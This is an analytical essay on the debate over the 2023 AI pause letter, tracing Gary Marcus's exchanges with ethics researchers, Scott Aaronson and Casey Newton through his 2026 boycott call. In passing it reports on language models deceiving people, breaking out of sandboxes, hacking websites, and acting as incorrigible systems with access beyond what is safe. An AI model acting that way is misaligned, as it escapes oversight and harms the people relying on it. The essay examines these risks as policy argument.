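Critics objected to the letter for opposite reasons. Several AI ethics researchers thought it greatly exaggerated AI's power, which helped the companies selling it. They criticised the letter or its signatories in general, and Marcus answered them as one of those signatories. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who criticised Marcus by name, thought some signatories had long understated AI's power and could not coherently call for a halt now.

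### Whether the letter helped AI companies

The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots* after its image of a system that strings words together by probability, without understanding. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argued that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the acts of the people and corporations deploying it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

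According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, these critics agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the debate towards imagined digital minds. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great weight to the far future, and wrote that they were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed. This criticism applies to Marcus only as one of the thousands who signed.

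In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and so promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". She also said that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the letter might help the companies it was meant to restrain. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they called it "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. They thought such criticism advertised companies by portraying them as makers of "otherworldly tools", and gave them an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had already cited the danger of misuse as a reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more fear to lead companies to lock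 down their models further, making it harder for outside researchers to examine them.

They thought the letter focused on the wrong form of each risk. On jobs, they were less worried about machines replacing everyone than about companies using artists' work without payment and paying people under $2 an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT. On misinformation, they argued that propagandists find it easy to write false stories and hard to get anyone to read them. They worried more about careless use, such as at the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41.

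Marcus does not fit neatly on either side of this dispute. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he put present harms first. He had similar concerns about people relying on unreliable software and about connecting models to other systems. But he was also very worried about deliberate mass disinformation, which they considered speculative.

A reader of Marcus's *The Open Letter Controversy* put the objection to him more kindly, saying that he had explained his position brilliantly but that it had "gotten lost" through his association with the institute and with people who talked up AGI.

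### Marcus's reply to the ethics researchers

Marcus replied that people should judge the letter by its contents, not by who wrote or sponsored it. This is a fair answer to critics who cared mainly about Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, but a much weaker one to Gebru and her co-authors, or to Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to the contents. Marcus himself thought the text was too "hypey" about AGI, so he largely agreed with them on that point.

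Marcus also complained that most critics had proposed no alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, had proposed regulating AI applications through product safety and consumer protection. Their proposal was close to the scheme Marcus had proposed in February, which was modelled on drug approval.

Marcus mainly replied that concern about one harm need not exclude concern about others. He found DAIR's conclusion reasonable and considered opposition to exploitative labour practices a legitimate cause, but saw "an unfortunate kind of imperialism" in treating one cause as *the* focus rather than *a* focus. He asked why DAIR had not also mentioned mass misinformation or cybercrime, since all these problems required people to rein in errant software.

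Techdirt quotes Narayanan calling long-term worries about AI "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. He and Marcus therefore disagreed more about attention than about which risks exist, and neither offered any measurement of whether talk of extinction crowds out talk of labour or security. In his later reply to Casey Newton, Marcus accepted that attention can be scarce, approvingly citing Bender's point that enthusiasm for LLMs had "sucked the oxygen from the rest of the room". Hype about superintelligence could presumably do the same.

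Marcus had a stronger argument when he wrote that the critics had missed an opportunity. He reasoned that Gebru and Bender, after all they had written against LLMs, could hardly think building GPT-5 was a great idea, yet they had distanced themselves from a letter that opposed it. One of his readers suggested that people who wanted a pause for other reasons could write their own petitions, so that politicians would hear the same demand from several groups. Gebru and Bender could then have opposed GPT-5 without endorsing the letter's language about digital minds, but this would not have satisfied Narayanan and Kapoor. They argued that a pause did nothing about the harms of models already in use, and that politicians would choose it over harder measures, such as taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

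None of these replies addresses the charge that the letter's framing strengthened AI companies. Marcus could have pointed out that the letter asked OpenAI to stop work on its next flagship model, which would be unlikely to help the company. Aaronson, in *AI safety*, complained that the letter seemed designed to hold OpenAI back while its competitors caught up. But Marcus never expected the pause to happen. If he was right, the request for a pause was always likely to have no effect, and people would instead remember the letter's flattering description of the technology.

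### Aaronson's dilemma

Aaronson was known mainly for his work on quantum computing and was spending a year at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. He stressed that he was answering only for himself, and told a reader he owned no equity in the company. He did not dismiss the case for caution. In late March 2023, Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, wrote that a single major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. First, though, he had four questions for the signatories:

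1. Would their reasons also have justified pausing the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would they ever know that it was safe to resume?
4. Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier, and if so, how could they now call it dangerous?

Aaronson's last question poses a dilemma. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, then GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and laboratories should build it as fast as they can. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, then its critics should admit that it is smart. Aaronson thought that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who found GPT-4 both impressive and terrifying, could easily answer all four questions, but he did not share their conclusions.

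Aaronson had listed Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis among the signatories, and in the comments he made clear that Marcus was one of his targets. He accused Marcus, Bender and Noam Chomsky of failing to update their views after LLMs turned out to work so well. He also suspected that people who called GPT both unimpressive and terrifying disliked its success and were grabbing any argument against it. He pointed out that swaying elections or designing a virus would be impressive, so the reasons to fear GPT seemed to be the same as the reasons to admire it. A few days later, in *Quips are what I’ve got*, he added that if LLMs were mere stochastic parrots and scaling would not change that, he saw no reason to pause scaling.

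Neither Marcus nor Davis replied among the 199 responses to Aaronson's post, but other commenters argued their case. Hans Holander, who credited the idea to Marcus, compared LLMs to unreliable aeroplanes approved for mass travel. Another commenter, fred, pointed to flaws in log4j and OpenSSL that had caused security crises because so many programs depended on that software. He thought a foolish person matters far more once he has the keys to the White House. Marcus had made nearly the same point on 28 March, when he wrote that harm depends more on power than on intelligence.

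### An unreliable model with access to tools

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers who want refunds. At first the model only drafts replies. It handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 1 in 100 wrong, or ten a day. Staff read every draft and catch nine of the mistakes, so one bad email goes out each day.

The company then buys a smarter model that gets only 1 in 1,000 requests wrong, lets it pay refunds and change customer records itself, and gives it 100,000 requests a day. It now makes 100 mistakes a day. Because it is nearly always right, staff have stopped looking closely and catch only ten. The model is ten times as reliable, but 90 times as many mistakes get past the staff, and each one now moves money or alters a record.

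The numbers are invented, but they show what is wrong with the first half of the dilemma. Aaronson told his commenters that he did not believe smarter always means safer, only that people who blame stupidity should expect smarter models to be safer "all else being equal". That is true, but all else is unlikely to be equal, because companies give better models more work and more access. A still better model might be safer again. At 1 mistake in a million, the same company would see about one mistake every ten days. Scaling therefore makes such a system safer only if reliability improves faster than access grows, and nobody can settle by logic alone whether it will.

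There was already a little evidence that smarter models are not always safer. One commenter cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which GPT-4 was more likely than its predecessor to produce misinformation. Aaronson agreed that smarter models might get better at both following safety instructions and deceiving people.

The other half of the dilemma is harder for Marcus, because deliberate misuse can become more dangerous as a model gets more competent. The terrorists he had imagined releasing new diseases, for instance, would need accurate biology, so he was partly afraid of what the models could do well. He could consistently say that LLMs are good at some things and bad at others, and dangerous for both reasons. But then he would have to accept part of Aaronson's point, that some of the danger comes from the models being impressive.

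### Casey Newton's version

The technology journalist Casey Newton made a related criticism in a late 2024 essay on AI sceptics. He contrasted the "fun" of saying AI was fake with mounting evidence that it was "real and dangerous". He associated Marcus with the view that LLMs were a passing Silicon Valley folly and that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

Marcus replied that this was not his view. He said he had always expected AGI to come, though not soon, and LLMs to survive as one tool among many. He also accused Newton of a false dichotomy, since an AI can be both overrated and dangerous. He argued that a model whose output isn't tied to facts can churn out propaganda, and that one that makes things up could do great harm if an army used it to choose targets. He did not think this was far-fetched, because OpenAI had just announced that it would work with Anduril,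 a weapons company.

Newton also made a subtler point, which Marcus treated less fairly. In a passage Marcus quotes, Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but argued that his work was very useful to people who believed it. Marcus called this disgraceful and compared it to blaming Taylor Swift because some murderers like her music. But Newton's claim was about influence, like the ethics researchers' worry about what readers would take from the pause letter. Marcus can hardly be blamed for every careless reader, but someone who hears mostly that LLMs are overrated could easily conclude that there is nothing to prepare for, which is the opposite of what Marcus believes.

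### Whether his reasons support a training pause

In the refund example, the trouble starts only when the company connects the model to customers and a payment system. On this reasoning, Marcus had good grounds for the deployment pause he proposed in February 2023 but weaker grounds for the training pause called for in the letter he signed.

Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in his follow-up post. He placed Marcus and Davis closer to the ethics camp than to people worried about superintelligence, and thought this camp wanted to prevent widespread adoption of tools like GPT much more than it wanted to stop scaling for research. He rejected that aim too, because he thought the same arguments would have stopped the printing press and he did not see how anyone could study a technology's social effects before society used it.

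Marcus had partial answers to both points. He compared AI to medicine, aviation and cars, which governments regulate, and noted that seat-belt laws had saved about 300,000 lives. The staged releases he proposed in February are one way to study effects before everyone is exposed. Neither answer does much to support a pause in training, since seat-belt laws and drug approval govern what reaches the public. Aaronson's own alternative was fairly similar. He wanted people to agree in advance on "fire alarms", such as a chatbot helping terrorists make weapons, and to delay releasing a model if trends suggested it would set one off.

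The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Aaronson's first post, also favoured starting with a pause on deployment, partly because deployment is easier to check. He added that a company unable to sell its models would have much less reason to train new ones, so a deployment pause might slow training anyway.

Marcus would need a further premise to argue from his worries to a training pause. He might argue that companies cannot resist releasing what they have built, or that trained models leak. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop, and no government can easily recall a model like that. Or Marcus might argue that he could be wrong about how far LLMs would go. These arguments are reasonable, but his replies to critics in 2023 relied mostly on the unreliability of systems that companies were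 already selling.

### The 2026 boycott call

Marcus returned to the subject on 9 September 2026 in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), which called for a public boycott. He argued that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent and had no serious plan for the risks. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had just put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He also cited Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had openly acknowledged the lack of a solution.

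Marcus did not share Hubinger's fear. He thought humans were too widely spread, diverse and resilient for machines to wipe them out, though there might be casualties. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", he wrote, using p(doom) as shorthand for the probability that AI ends humanity. He worried instead about catastrophes short of extinction, including AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

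So he was using a claim he did not believe as evidence against the people who made it. The argument works up to a point, because if staff at a company think their product may kill everyone and carry on building it, that is alarming even if they are wrong about the product. But repeating the claim also gives it a wider audience, which is what the ethics researchers had objected to in 2023. Bender was still making that objection in May 2026, when, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour. Marcus allowed that some of the talk might be marketing, but thought there were real risks behind it.

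Marcus still held that the machines were dangerous because they were "too unreliable" rather than "too smart", and still compared them to bulls in a china shop. But his list of catastrophes doesn't fit that explanation well. A model that designs a working pathogen or brings down a power grid has not failed through incompetence. He also contrasted LLMs with search engines and route planners, which, he wrote, had never unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. The contrast only makes sense if LLMs can do these things, and a weaker model would be less able to. Hacking therefore fits poorly with both the idea that smarter models are safer and the idea that intelligence is not the problem, because the models he describes are capable enough to break in and too unreliable for anyone to be sure they won't.

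His view of what to pause had changed more. In 2023 he had preferred a pause on deployment and gone along with one on training. Now he wanted to pause "building (or at least deploying)" what he called incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values, until there were better technical and political answers. He did not explain the change, but his remark about sandboxes suggests a good reason for it. If a model can escape during testing, keeping it off the market is not enough. He still opposed a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, and wanted developers either to make LLMs reliable or to start again with systems that behave predictably.

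Marcus also wrote that he had lost faith in the government. He had been optimistic when he testified to the US Senate in 2023, but by his account nothing substantial had come to a vote since. A boycott appealed to him as a last resort because it did not need the government's help. It would work in the way Barak had described, by making new models less profitable, though customers cannot boycott models that a company trains only for its own use. In 2023 Marcus had listed China among the practical objections to a pause, but he now thought the answer was obvious: "It is time to make a deal with China."
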